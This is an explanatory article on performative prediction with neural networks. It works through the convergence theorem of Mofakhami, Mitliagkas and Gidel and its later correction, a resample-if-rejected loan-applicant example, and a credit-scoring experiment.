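# Performative Prediction with Neural Networks: when retraining settles on data the model has shifted

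## Models that change the data they are retrained on

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. The usual example is a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants respond to the scoring, the bank fits a new model to the resulting records, and applicants respond to that one too. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, gave conditions under which such a loop settles when the model is a neural network. As far as they knew, every earlier proof that repeated retraining settles had required a training loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network's loss generally is not. They avoided this requirement by having the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, but their proof needs stricter assumptions about how the data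 may shift. They have since corrected the main theorem.

Mofakhami was a master's student of Gidel and Ioannis Mitliagkas at Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. Mila's page on Mitliagkas lists optimization and the dynamics of games among his subjects, and this problem falls roughly within those areas. Mofakhami and colleagues presented a first version of the paper at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on distribution shifts, and the full paper followed in 2023 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

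### Predictions that act on their targets

The concern that a prediction can change what it predicts is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. Suppose a forecast between 0 and 1 causes an outcome between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 cannot be above its outcome and a forecast of 1 cannot be below its outcome, so by continuity some forecast must equal its outcome. This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who revises after every outcome will arrive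 at it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) brought the problem into the standard theory of machine learning. In its loan example, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that customers who learn of the model may change their payment patterns or other financial features, so that the correlations in the historical records no longer hold. The bank could perhaps account for the effect of the interest rate by predicting default at a given interest rate, but Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the customers' reaction as harder to fix.

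### Stable and optimal models

Let θ denote a model's parameters. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For the bank, D(θ) describes the features and eventual defaults of the people who apply while scorecard θ is in use. The bank usually does not know D and sees only data that results from its current model.

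Under this map, a given model always yields the same data, whatever the bank deployed before. The map also describes the population after everyone has finished reacting. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this may take hours for drivers who follow a navigation system and years for loan applicants, who have to learn how the model treats them. A bank that retrains every quarter may therefore be fitting its models to a population that is still reacting, which the basic theory does not cover.

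A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a record z. Repeated risk minimization is the idealized form of retraining: deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit the best model to them, deploy that, and repeat. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns it unchanged, which means that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

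- stable: θ* minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ*);
- optimal: θ* minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ).

The definitions differ only in the last symbol, but checking them requires different evidence. A bank can check stability by refitting on the records it has and seeing whether that produces a better model. Optimality depends on how models the bank has never deployed would perform on data it has never seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the evidence available at a stable point never contradicts the model, even when some other model would have a lower loss after deployment.

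### A loop small enough to compute by hand

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-parameter problem to show how gradient descent can fail in this setting. The same problem, with its constants set to 1, also illustrates full retraining. The model is a single number θ. After deployment, every record takes the value z = 1 + εθ, so ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. For fixed z, the loss θ²/2 − zθ is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ.

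| Round | θ when ε = 0.25 | Resulting data | θ when ε = 1.5 | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.3125 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 1.3281 | 4.75 | 8.125 |

With ε = 0.25, the models approach 4/3, the only value that satisfies θ = 1 + 0.25θ, and each round of retraining reduces the distance to it to a quarter. With ε = 1.5, a stable model also exists, at θ = −2, but each round multiplies the distance to it by 1.5, so the models diverge. Retraining can therefore fail to reach a stable model even when one exists.

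The stable model, θ = 4/3, has a higher loss than the optimal model, θ = 2. When each θ is evaluated on the data it produces, the loss is θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ, or θ²/4 − θ, which reaches its minimum of −1 at θ = 2 and is about −0.89 at θ = 4/3. Suppose a bank starts at the optimum and retrains. The data are at 1.5, so the best fit is θ = 1.5, which would lower the loss from −1 to −1.125 if the data stayed there. But deploying the new model moves the data to 1.375, and the loss rises to about −0.94. Further retraining brings θ down to 4/3.

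This loss is somewhat odd because it falls when the data move upward, but the gap also appears with ordinary squared error. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a feature x is +1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μx + εθx, and the model predicts ½ + θx. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 0.75 for a person with x = +1, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77. It overstates the chance but has the lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme prediction moves the true chance further from ½ and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

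### The theorem of 2020

The size of ε accounted for the difference between the two runs in the table. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, with conditions on both the data and the loss.

The condition on the data is sensitivity. It bounds how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the Euclidean distance between two parameter vectors. The loss must be β-smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the record or the parameters. It must also be γ-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola of curvature γ.

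If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, the contraction factor.

The ratio εβ/γ comes from comparing the best fits to the data from two deployed models, θ and θ′. At the best fit to the data from θ′, the slope of the average loss on that data is zero (leaving aside fits at the edge of the allowed range). The data from θ differ from the data from θ′ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so at that same point the slope of the average loss on the data from θ is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Because the loss curves upward at rate γ or more, a point where the slope is s is at most s/γ from the minimum. The two best fits are therefore at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and retraining brings the models closer together whenever the ratio is below 1.

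In the hand-computed loop, β and γ are both 1, so the factor equals ε and the bound is exact. Even when the factor is below 1, its size affects how quickly retraining settles. Ten rounds shrink the distance about a millionfold if the factor is 0.25, but leave about a third of it if the factor is 0.9. For a lender, each round could take years because defaults take time to appear.

A factor above 1 does not prove that a particular loop will diverge. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked with a credit-scoring simulator built on 18,357 real loan records, in which the theorem covers sensitivities up to about 0.011. Retraining still reached a stable point when they set the sensitivity ε to 100. The conditions are nevertheless tight in the sense that if any one of them fails, it is possible to construct a problem in which retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues did so for strong convexity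 with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. Retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so from any start other than 0 it ends up alternating between the two forever, for every positive ε.

### Why a neural network falls outside it

That counterexample is a problem for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters, let alone strongly convex. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that it predicts abx. If it is trained with squared error on one record with x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but ½ at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so this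 loss is not convex.

For logistic regression, Perdomo and colleagues obtained strong convexity by adding a penalty on large parameters. This works badly here because a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) cancels the downward curve at the origin only if λ is at least 1, and the best fit is then a = b = 0, so the network predicts zero for everyone.

As a function of the network's output f, however, the same squared error, ½(f − y)², is a parabola with curvature 1. The difficulty comes entirely from how the output depends on the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues credit Bengio and co-authors with noticing in 2005 that most losses for training neural networks are convex in the network's output, and set out to use that fact for retraining.

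### From parameters to predictions

Convexity in the predictions helps little as long as the data still depend on the parameters. The 2020 argument uses distance between parameters to measure both how much the data shift and how far the best fit moves, but that distance can be a poor measure of how much a network's predictions change. For example, the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are far apart as parameters but give every applicant the same score.

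Mofakhami and colleagues replace D(θ) with D(f_θ), where f_θ is the prediction function, the rule that turns an applicant's features into a score. Two networks that give the same outputs must therefore lead to the same data, however different their weights are. Retraining and the definition of a stable model stay the same, but sensitivity now limits how far the data may move for a given change in the predictions, and the proof tracks the distance between successive prediction functions. Guaranteeing convergence also required replacing the Wasserstein distance with a stricter measure of shift.

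"Performative Prediction with Neural Networks" presents the new formulation as more natural because only a model's final predictions matter once it is in use, whatever parameters led to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues largely agree. Institutions tend to keep their models private, so outsiders see only the outputs. A driver, for example, reacts to the recommended route without access to the model's weights. They quote an earlier paper by Izzo and co-authors, which allows for reactions to exact parameters only if the population "consists mostly of data scientists".

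They also point out that a map on parameters is more general, since any reaction to predictions is indirectly a reaction to the parameters that produce them, and they keep the older form for most of their survey. The new formulation is therefore less general. It excludes populations that respond differently to two models with identical outputs, though it is hard to think of a case in lending where that would happen. A more realistic worry is that applicants see less than the prediction function. Most learn only about their own application and perhaps a few others, and Kehrenberg and colleagues cite work in which people must guess the model from a few such samples.

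The switch also changes what it means for the loop to settle. Mofakhami and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable classifier whose predictions are unique, though its weights need not be. Two runs of the same loop could therefore end with quite different networks that agree on every applicant's score.

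## The conditions to check and what the corrected theorem proves

The convergence theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues has four conditions. A developer can check on paper the two that concern the loss, but the two that concern the population are much harder to check because they involve data from models that nobody has deployed.

Here f, f′ and h are any prediction functions that the chosen class of models can produce. The distance between two models, ‖f − f′‖, is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions over the base distribution, which is the data from before any deployment. ‖f − f′‖_h is the same difference measured over the people who appear while model h is in use. The loss ℓ(a, y) depends on a prediction a and an outcome y, and ℓ′ is its derivative with respect to a.

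| Condition | Formula | Plain meaning | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared sensitivity | χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖² | Models with similar predictions bring about similar data | Population |
| Bounded norm ratio | c‖f − f′‖²_h ≤ ‖f − f′‖² ≤ C‖f − f′‖²_h | Two models are about as far apart on the people who appear after a deployment as on those who appeared before | Population |
| Strong convexity in the prediction | ℓ(a, y) ≥ ℓ(b, y) + (a − b)ℓ′(b, y) + (γ/2)(a − b)² | For a fixed outcome, the loss curves upward in the prediction at rate γ or more | Loss |
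| Bounded gradient | −M ≤ ℓ′(a, y) ≤ M | A small change in a prediction changes the loss by at most M times as much | Loss |

If the class of functions is convex, the contraction factor is √(Cε)M/γ, and retraining settles when this is below 1. The square root appears because ε now bounds a squared distance, so its values are not comparable with those in the 2020 theorem.

### Checking the loss

Squared error, ½(a − y)², has γ = 1 and slope a − y. If predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, then M = 1 and the loss meets the conditions. The network can have any number of layers, as long as a final step, such as a sigmoid, keeps its output in that range. Without such a limit, a − y has no bound and no M exists. For a classifier with d outputs between 0 and 1, M is √d.

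Mofakhami and colleagues call the gradient condition very mild, since any continuously differentiable loss satisfies it once the predictions are bounded. Log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is an exception because its slope for a person who defaults is −1/a, which grows without bound in magnitude as the predicted probability a approaches 0. A developer can restrict predictions to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, but M is then 100 while γ stays at about 1. With squared error, the factor is below 1 if Cε is below 1. With log loss restricted in this way, Cε would have to be below 0.0001.

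### Checking the population

The chi-squared divergence in the sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) = ∫ (p_f′(z) − p_f(z))² / p_f(z) dz,

where p_f is the density of the records z that model f brings about. Because of the division by p_f, a shift counts for more where records were rare. Suppose that the self-employed make up 20% of applicants under one scorecard and 25% under the next. Sorting applicants into just these two groups gives a divergence of 0.05²/0.2 + 0.05²/0.8, or about 0.016. A rise from 1% to 6% gives about 0.25, and a rise from 0% to 5% gives infinity.

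All the induced distributions must therefore have the same support, meaning that they put mass in the same places. The condition applies to every pair of models in both orders, and its right-hand side is finite whenever predictions are bounded. If one model produced a kind of record that another ruled out, the divergence would be infinite and no ε would satisfy the condition. The loop computed by hand in the previous section fails the condition because all its records have the single value 1 + εθ, so any two different models produce data that doesn't overlap, even though retraining converges when the effect is weak. The same problem could arise for a lender if applicants brought exactly the minimum deposit that the model rewards. Raising the minimum from 10% to 10.1% would move people only slightly, so the Wasserstein-1 distance would be small, but the chi-squared divergence would be infinite.

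If no two records are more than d apart, the new condition's chi-squared requirement is stronger than the old condition's Wasserstein-1 requirement. Chi-squared sensitivity ε then implies Wasserstein-1 sensitivity of at most (d/√2)√ε, but the converse fails.

A bank that has used two scorecards can look for a violation by dividing the divergence between the two sets of records by the mean squared difference between the scores. Sorting records into groups cannot raise the divergence, so even the crude comparison above gives a valid lower limit on ε. If the scores had a root-mean-square difference of 0.1, the move from 20% to 25% self-employed would imply that ε is at least 0.0156/0.01, or about 1.6. With squared error and outputs between 0 and 1, the factor would then exceed 1 and the theorem would not apply. A low ratio would not prove that the condition holds, because the condition covers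 every pair of models in the class and the bank has tried only two. The calculation also cannot separate the scorecard's effect from any change in the economy between the two deployments.

The bounded norm ratio condition holds if no deployment makes any kind of applicant more than C times rarer than in the base distribution, or more than 1/c times as common. Suppose the self-employed make up 20% of applicants in the base distribution but 5% after a deployment. If two models disagree only about the self-employed, the squared distance between them is then a quarter as large on the new data as on the base distribution, so C must be at least 4. Retraining uses little data on people who have stopped applying, and a large C allows for the errors this can cause.

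A lender that has scored applicants for decades may have no records from before its first model. The proof uses the base distribution only as a fixed reference for measuring distances, so the lender could use records from its current scorecard instead, provided that both population conditions hold relative to them.

### The proof for a convex class

A class of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Part (a) of the theorem covers such classes. Take two deployed models, f and f′, and let g and g′ be the best fits to the data that each brings about. The theorem states that

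‖g − g′‖ ≤ (√(Cε)M/γ) ‖f − f′‖.

In the steps below, E_f is the average over the data from f, and ℓ′(g) is the slope of the loss at g's prediction. With several outputs, the products become dot products.

1. **Strong convexity.** Compare g with g′ on the data from f. Writing out the strong convexity condition in both directions and adding the two lines cancels the losses themselves and leaves γ‖g − g′‖²_f ≤ E_f[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g′)] − E_f[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g)].

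2. **Optimality.** Since g is the best fit to the data from f, and every mixture of g and g′ is also in the class, the loss cannot fall as one moves from g towards g′. The last term, E_f[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g)], is therefore zero or positive and can be dropped. By the same argument for g′ on its own data, E_f′[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g′)] is zero or negative, so subtracting it keeps the inequality true. With u = (g′ − g)ℓ′(g′), this gives γ‖g − g′‖²_f ≤ E_f[u] − E_f′[u].

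3. **Cauchy-Schwarz.** The right-hand side is now the difference between two averages of the same quantity, which is the integral of u(p_f − p_f′). Multiplying and dividing by p_f and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it by the root mean square of u times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The gradient bound makes the root mean square of u at most M‖g − g′‖_f, and sensitivity makes the other term at most √ε‖f − f′‖. Cancelling ‖g − g′‖_f from both sides leaves ‖g − g′‖_f ≤ (√ε M/γ)‖f − f′‖.

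4. **Change of norm.** The left side is an average over the data from f and the right side is an average over the base distribution. By the norm ratio condition, ‖g − g′‖ is at most √C times ‖g − g′‖_f, which brings in the missing √C.

5. **Banach's fixed-point theorem.** If a map brings every two points closer by at least a fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from anywhere. The map here takes a deployed model to its retrained successor, so the fixed point is the stable model. Banach's theorem also needs the class to contain the limits of its own sequences, which the theorem leaves implicit.

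The third step also shows why the divergence had to change. The quantity u contains the fitted networks' predictions, which may differ sharply for two similar applicants. A Wasserstein bound would need a limit on how steeply u varies from record to record, while the chi-squared bound needs only a limit on the size of u. If Wasserstein-1 sensitivity replaces the chi-squared condition, retraining can oscillate forever.

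These steps do not require the loss to be convex in the weights. For example, the two-weight network of the previous section, which predicts abx, has a loss that is not convex in a and b. But the functions it can produce are the multiples of x, and an average of two multiples of x is another multiple of x. If ab is limited to a fixed range, this class of functions is convex, so part (a) can apply where the 2020 theorem cannot.

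The theorem assumes that each round of retraining finds the exact best fit to the whole distribution. But a bank has only a finite sample, and gradient descent on a network may stop at weights worse than the best available.

### What the published version got wrong

Unlike in the two-weight example, the functions that a network of fixed size can compute usually do not form a convex class. For example, a network with one hidden unit can compute max(0, x), and another can compute max(0, −x), but their average, |x|/2, takes two hidden units. In general, averaging two networks with 6 hidden units each takes a network with 12, and the result is exact only if the output layer is linear.

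Mofakhami and colleagues stated the theorem in the 2023 proceedings for any class of functions, with the factor √(Cε)M/γ. Their proof, in the supplement, used the optimality step above and assumed in a parenthesis, "(supposing it is convex)", that the function space contains the mixtures of g and g′. For a network of fixed size, g may be the best fit the network can achieve while some mixture of g and g′, which the network cannot compute, fits better. The loss may then decrease from g toward g′, and the inequality in that step can fail. The published theorem therefore had no valid proof for neural networks. An erratum on the first page of the proceedings version now mentions "some inaccuracies" and directs readers to the updated paper.

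The correction took two rounds. In August 2024 the authors split the theorem, keeping the original claim for convex classes as part (a) and adding a part (b) for the rest. For non-convex classes, this version bounded only the gap between successive models:

‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ‖ ≤ 2q‖fₜ − fₜ₋₁‖ + 2κC/(γc), where q = √(Cε)M/γ.

Here κ is an approximation error, explained below. The last term does not shrink from round to round, so the inequality allows the model to keep moving by a small fixed amount forever. Steps of 0.01 in the same direction would add up to a large change after enough rounds. The February 2025 version fixes this by bounding the distance to a stable function. That bound is in the appendix, but the formal statement of part (b) still gives the inequality for successive models.

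### What the theorem now proves for networks

Part (b) holds only for squared error. With this loss, the best prediction for a person is the average outcome among people with the same features, which for a lender is the true default rate. No real network will match these rates exactly, so the theorem assumes that, whatever model is in use, some network in the class comes within κ of them.

The loop then approaches a function f*, the stable function among all functions, including those that the network cannot compute. If a bank could deploy any scoring rule at all, f* would be the one whose scores match the true default rates of the people who apply while it is in use. The bound is

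‖fₜ₊₁ − f*‖ ≤ 2q‖fₜ − f*‖ + (3q + 2C/(γc) + √(C/c))κ.

If 2q is below 1, repeated retraining brings the network within O(κ) of f*. With squared error and outputs between 0 and 1, this condition requires Cε to be below ¼, whereas part (a) required only that it be below 1.

The factor of 2 comes from the strong convexity step. Without a convex class, the proof can use the inequality in only one direction, which gives γ/2 instead of γ. It also needs a substitute for the optimality condition on g′. At the true default rates, the slope of squared error averages to zero for every kind of applicant. Since g′ is close to those rates, the average slope at g′ is also close to zero, off by at most a multiple of κ. This argument relies on the form of squared error, so part (b) does not extend to other losses.

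The neighbourhood can be large in practice. Suppose that C = 1.25, c = 0.8 and M = γ = 1, so that the population changes fairly little. If q is 0.4, the bound eventually settles at about 28κ. A network that can match the true default rates to within 0.01 is then guaranteed only to end up within 0.28 of f*, which is a weak guarantee for a score between 0 and 1. If q is 0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.06. The actual distance may be much smaller, but a developer who wants a useful guarantee needs 2q well below 1 as well as an accurate network.

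A larger network can make κ smaller. Mofakhami and colleagues cite a result by Yarotsky that networks of rectified linear units can approximate any function of limited steepness as closely as desired, given enough units. This makes the assumption plausible if default rates vary smoothly with the features. A bank still cannot use the result to find κ for its own network, because the true default rates are unknown.

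Part (b) also requires a condition that it does not state explicitly. To show that f* exists, the paper applies part (a) to the set of all measurable functions, which is convex. The population conditions must then hold for scoring rules that no network in the class can produce, and the approximation assumption must hold at f* itself.

Part (b) does not prove that a stable network exists, so the model may keep changing from round to round after it enters the neighbourhood. The uniqueness claim is also weaker than in the convex case, where any two runs must end with the same predictions. Two runs with a network of fixed size could end with different scores for the same applicant, as long as both stay near f*.

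### A faster rate, again for convex classes

The constant C entered the proof only because it measured distances in two ways. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, removed it from the factor. The group includes Mofakhami and Gidel, and first posted the paper in December 2024. They define sensitivity by

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²_f,

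so that the distance between two models is an average over the people who appear under f. The Cauchy-Schwarz step then ends with the same norm on both sides, no change of norm is necessary, and the factor is √ε M/γ.

This ε is defined differently from the earlier one, so dropping C does not necessarily shrink the factor by √C. A population with sensitivity ε under the old definition has sensitivity at most Cε under the new one. The new factor is never larger than the old one, and it is smaller whenever the new sensitivity is below Cε.

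The change complicates the last step of the proof because distances now depend on which model is in use, and Banach's theorem requires a single fixed distance. Khorsandi and colleagues first prove that a stable model exists, using Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which applies to a continuous map from a convex and compact set into itself. They then use the data from that stable model to measure every distance, and show that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most √ε M/γ. The continuity argument still requires C and c to be finite, but their values no longer affect the speed of convergence.

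They also present a lower bound to show that the new rate is tight, meaning that the same assumptions cannot guarantee a smaller factor. Their example uses normal distributions, but their formula for the divergence is not the Pearson chi-squared divergence in their assumption. A simpler example shows that the conclusion still holds. Suppose that a model gives everyone the same prediction θ, that the outcome is 1 or −1, and that deploying the model makes the chance of a 1 equal to ½ + 0.4θ. With squared error, the best fit is the average outcome, 0.8θ, so each round multiplies the distance to the stable model, θ = 0, by 0.8. If θ may range from −0.01 to 0.01, ε is just over 0.64 and M is 1.01, so the theorem gives a factor of 0.808. Narrowing the range brings the theorem's factor as close to 0.8 as desired.

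The theorem of Khorsandi and colleagues, like part (a), assumes a convex class of functions, so it does not cover a typical network of fixed size. The guarantee for such a network is still the one in part (b), with a factor of 2√(Cε)M/γ.

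## A worked case: loan applicants who reapply when rejected

Mofakhami and colleagues constructed a population that meets their conditions, which they call resample-if-rejected. In it, a rejected applicant returns with features drawn at random from the base distribution. They took the idea from social media, where people often reword a rejected post and post it again.

### How the population reacts

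The model gives each applicant x a score f(x) between 0 and 1 − δ, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher predicted risk of default. Each record in the new data arises in three steps:

1. Draw an applicant x from the base distribution.
2. Reject the applicant with probability f(x) + δ.
3. Keep the record of an accepted applicant. Replace a rejected applicant with a new draw from the base distribution.

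The bank does not screen the replacement. Every round also starts again from the base distribution.

Suppose δ is 0.7 and 200 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed. A model gives the self-employed the highest possible score, 0.3, and everyone else 0. The bank then rejects all 200 self-employed applicants and about 560 of the other 800. A fifth of the 760 replacements, or 152, are self-employed, so the self-employed share falls from 20% to 15.2%.

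Mofakhami and colleagues adapted their code from WhyNot, a simulation package in which every applicant instead shifts certain features in proportion to the model's weights on them. Shifting a finite set of records generally gives them values they would not have under another model, which makes the chi-squared divergence infinite. Resampling avoids this because it changes only how common each kind of record is. It also makes applicants mimic other, randomly chosen people, which Kehrenberg and colleagues mention as an advantage because a record shifted by a formula may be unrealistic.

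Rejected applicants don't aim for a better score when they mimic others, but scores still improve somewhat because people with high scores are the most likely to be replaced. The average score on the new data is lower than on the base distribution by exactly the variance of the scores. At δ = 0.9, where all scores lie between 0 and 0.1, the difference is at most 0.0025.

### Deriving the constants

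Let p(x) be the base density and f̄ the average score over the base distribution. Accepted applicants contribute p(x)(1 − f(x) − δ) to the new density. Replacements contribute p(x) times the overall rejection rate, which is f̄ + δ. Adding the two gives

p_f(x) = p(x)(1 + f̄ − f(x)).

Both f̄ and f(x) lie between 0 and 1 − δ, so the factor in brackets lies between δ and 2 − δ. The bounded norm ratio condition therefore holds with C = 1/δ and c = 1/(2 − δ).

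For sensitivity, take two models f and f′. Their densities differ at x by p(x) times the amount by which f(x) − f′(x) departs from its own average. Squaring this, dividing by p_f(x), which is at least δp(x), and integrating gives

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ (1/δ) Var(f − f′) ≤ (1/δ)‖f − f′‖²,

so ε = 1/δ. The variance appears because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the new data unchanged. This derivation treats the features alone. It extends to whole records, which include the outcome, only if people with given features are as likely to default as before.

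The loss is squared error, with repayment coded as 0 and default as 1 − δ to match the range of the scores. This loss has γ = 1 and M = 1 − δ, so the contraction factor √(Cε)M/γ is (1 − δ)/δ for a convex class and twice that for a network of fixed size.

| δ | Factor, convex class | Factor, network | Rounds to cut the distance to 1%, network | Remaining distance from f*, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
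| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 30 | About 45κ |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 4 | About 5κ |

Mofakhami and colleagues give the formulas for the two factors. The last two columns are calculated from the theorem's bound. The number of rounds is calculated without κ, and the remaining distance is the most the bound allows after many rounds. A lender that retrained once a year would need 30 years to reach the first of these reductions at δ = 0.7.

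The bound on the remaining distance at δ = 0.7 is also large relative to the range of scores. The scores span only 0.3, so no two models can be further apart than that, and a bound of 45κ is informative only if κ is below about 0.007. At δ = 0.9 the scores span only 0.1, and κ must be below about 0.02 for the bound to be informative.

The network factor is below 1 only if δ exceeds two thirds. In the version published in 2023, Mofakhami and colleagues put the threshold at 0.5 for every class of functions. After the correction, the 0.5 threshold applies only to convex classes.

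Khorsandi and colleagues claim a smaller sensitivity for the same population under their own definition, which measures the distance between models on the data from f. Converting the old constants to that definition gives ε = 1/δ². They state

ε = (1/δ)(1 + (1 − δ)/(2√δ)),

which grows like δ^(−3/2) as δ approaches 0. At δ = 0.5 this is 2.71 instead of 4. It would lower the threshold for convex classes from 0.5 to about 0.44.

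The last step of the proof, however, replaces a distance with its square, which is not valid when the distance is small. A counterexample shows that the bound itself fails. Suppose δ is 0.5, and one model gives 1% of applicants the top score of 0.5 and everyone else 0, while another gives everyone 0. Deploying the first model cuts that group's share of applicants roughly in half. The divergence is then 3.86 times the squared distance between the models, more than the claimed maximum of 2.71. As the group gets smaller, the ratio approaches 1/δ², or 4. So if the class of models can single out arbitrarily small groups, the new definition gives no better constant here than the old one.

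### What the guarantee covers

Under the rule f(x) + δ, the bank rejects every applicant with probability at least δ. The guarantee for networks therefore applies only to a bank that rejects more than two thirds of applicants of every kind, whatever its model predicts. At δ = 0.9, even a bank with a perfectly accurate model has a 90% chance of rejecting someone certain to repay and a 100% chance of rejecting someone certain to default.

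The loop settles because applicants' chances of rejection can differ only so much, not because the rejection rate is high. The density formula above contains no δ, because the bank replaces the extra applicants it rejects due to δ with people drawn in the same proportions. A bank that rejected applicants with probability f(x) alone, which is never more than 1 − δ, would produce the same data. The network guarantee requires any two applicants' chances of rejection to differ by less than 1/3. Under that condition, no kind of applicant can become more than a third rarer or more common than in the base distribution.

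Here the applicants react only weakly, and the bank makes only weak use of the model. In the loan example of Kehrenberg and colleagues, the bank grants a loan if the predicted risk is below a threshold, so the chance of rejection jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off. Two almost identical models could then produce substantially different data if one scored a group just below the threshold and the other scored it just above. No finite ε could satisfy the sensitivity condition for all such pairs. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often react to decisions based on predictions, and leave sensitivity to decisions for future work.

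The example also may not depend much on the theorem. Redrawing all of a rejected applicant's features, along with the outcome, changes who is in the data but not how likely a person with given features is to default, so the best possible prediction for each person is the same in every round. A learner that could represent any function would find these predictions at the first retraining and keep them after that, for any δ above 0.

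A similar argument gives a better bound for networks than the theorem does. With squared error, retraining picks the network closest to the true default rates on the current data. Some network is within κ of those rates on the base distribution, so the norm ratio condition puts the retrained network within √(C/c)κ of them. At δ = 0.7, this bound is about 1.4κ after one round, while the theorem eventually gives 45κ. At δ = 0.1, where the theorem gives no guarantee, the bound is about 4.4κ. The feedback can still move a small network within that distance, because a network that cannot fit every applicant must trade off errors, and the best way to do so depends on who applies.

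### The credit-scoring experiment

Mofakhami and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that redraws only some features. They used *Give Me Some Credit*, a set of loan records released for a Kaggle competition, with 11 features per applicant and a label for default. One of the 11 is probably a constant, since WhyNot's code for the same data uses the last of its 11 parameters as a bias term.

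Performative Prediction with Neural Networks divides the features into strategic and non-strategic ones. People can easily change strategic features, such as the number of open credit lines and loans, without affecting whether they will default. The paper treats non-strategic features, such as monthly income, as causes of default. WhyNot lets applicants change three columns. In the experiment, a rejected applicant took the strategic features of another person, chosen at random, and kept everything else, including the default label.

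The classifier was a two-layer network with 6 hidden units and a scaled sigmoid that kept its output between 0 and 1 − δ. Each round trained it by gradient descent until the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹ from one step to the next. The experiment ran this loop at δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, then repeated it with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units at δ = 0.7 and 0.9.

The plots show the logarithm of the average loss in each round, after retraining and again after the population has reacted. Another plot shows accuracy for δ = 0.9. Mofakhami and colleagues report convergence at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as their theory predicts, including with the larger networks. They chose these values when the threshold still seemed to be 0.5, but both are also above the corrected threshold. At 0.1 and 0.4 the theory predicts neither convergence nor divergence, so no result from those two runs could have contradicted it.

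A loss curve is only indirect evidence that the model has settled, because two models that score people differently can have the same average loss. The theorem bounds the distance between prediction functions instead. The curves for different δ are also hard to compare, because the label coding shrinks the loss as δ rises. The largest possible loss is 0.405 at δ = 0.1 and 0.005 at δ = 0.9. Mofakhami and colleagues note that repeating a run may produce a different plot, since the resampling is random. Khorsandi and colleagues averaged 500 runs in their later test on the same data.

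Each round of training may have stopped short of the exact best fit, because gradient descent can slow to the stopping threshold, a change of 10⁻⁹, on a flat stretch of the loss or at a local minimum. The experiment still suggests that retraining can settle without exact minimization, at least for small networks and this kind of reaction.

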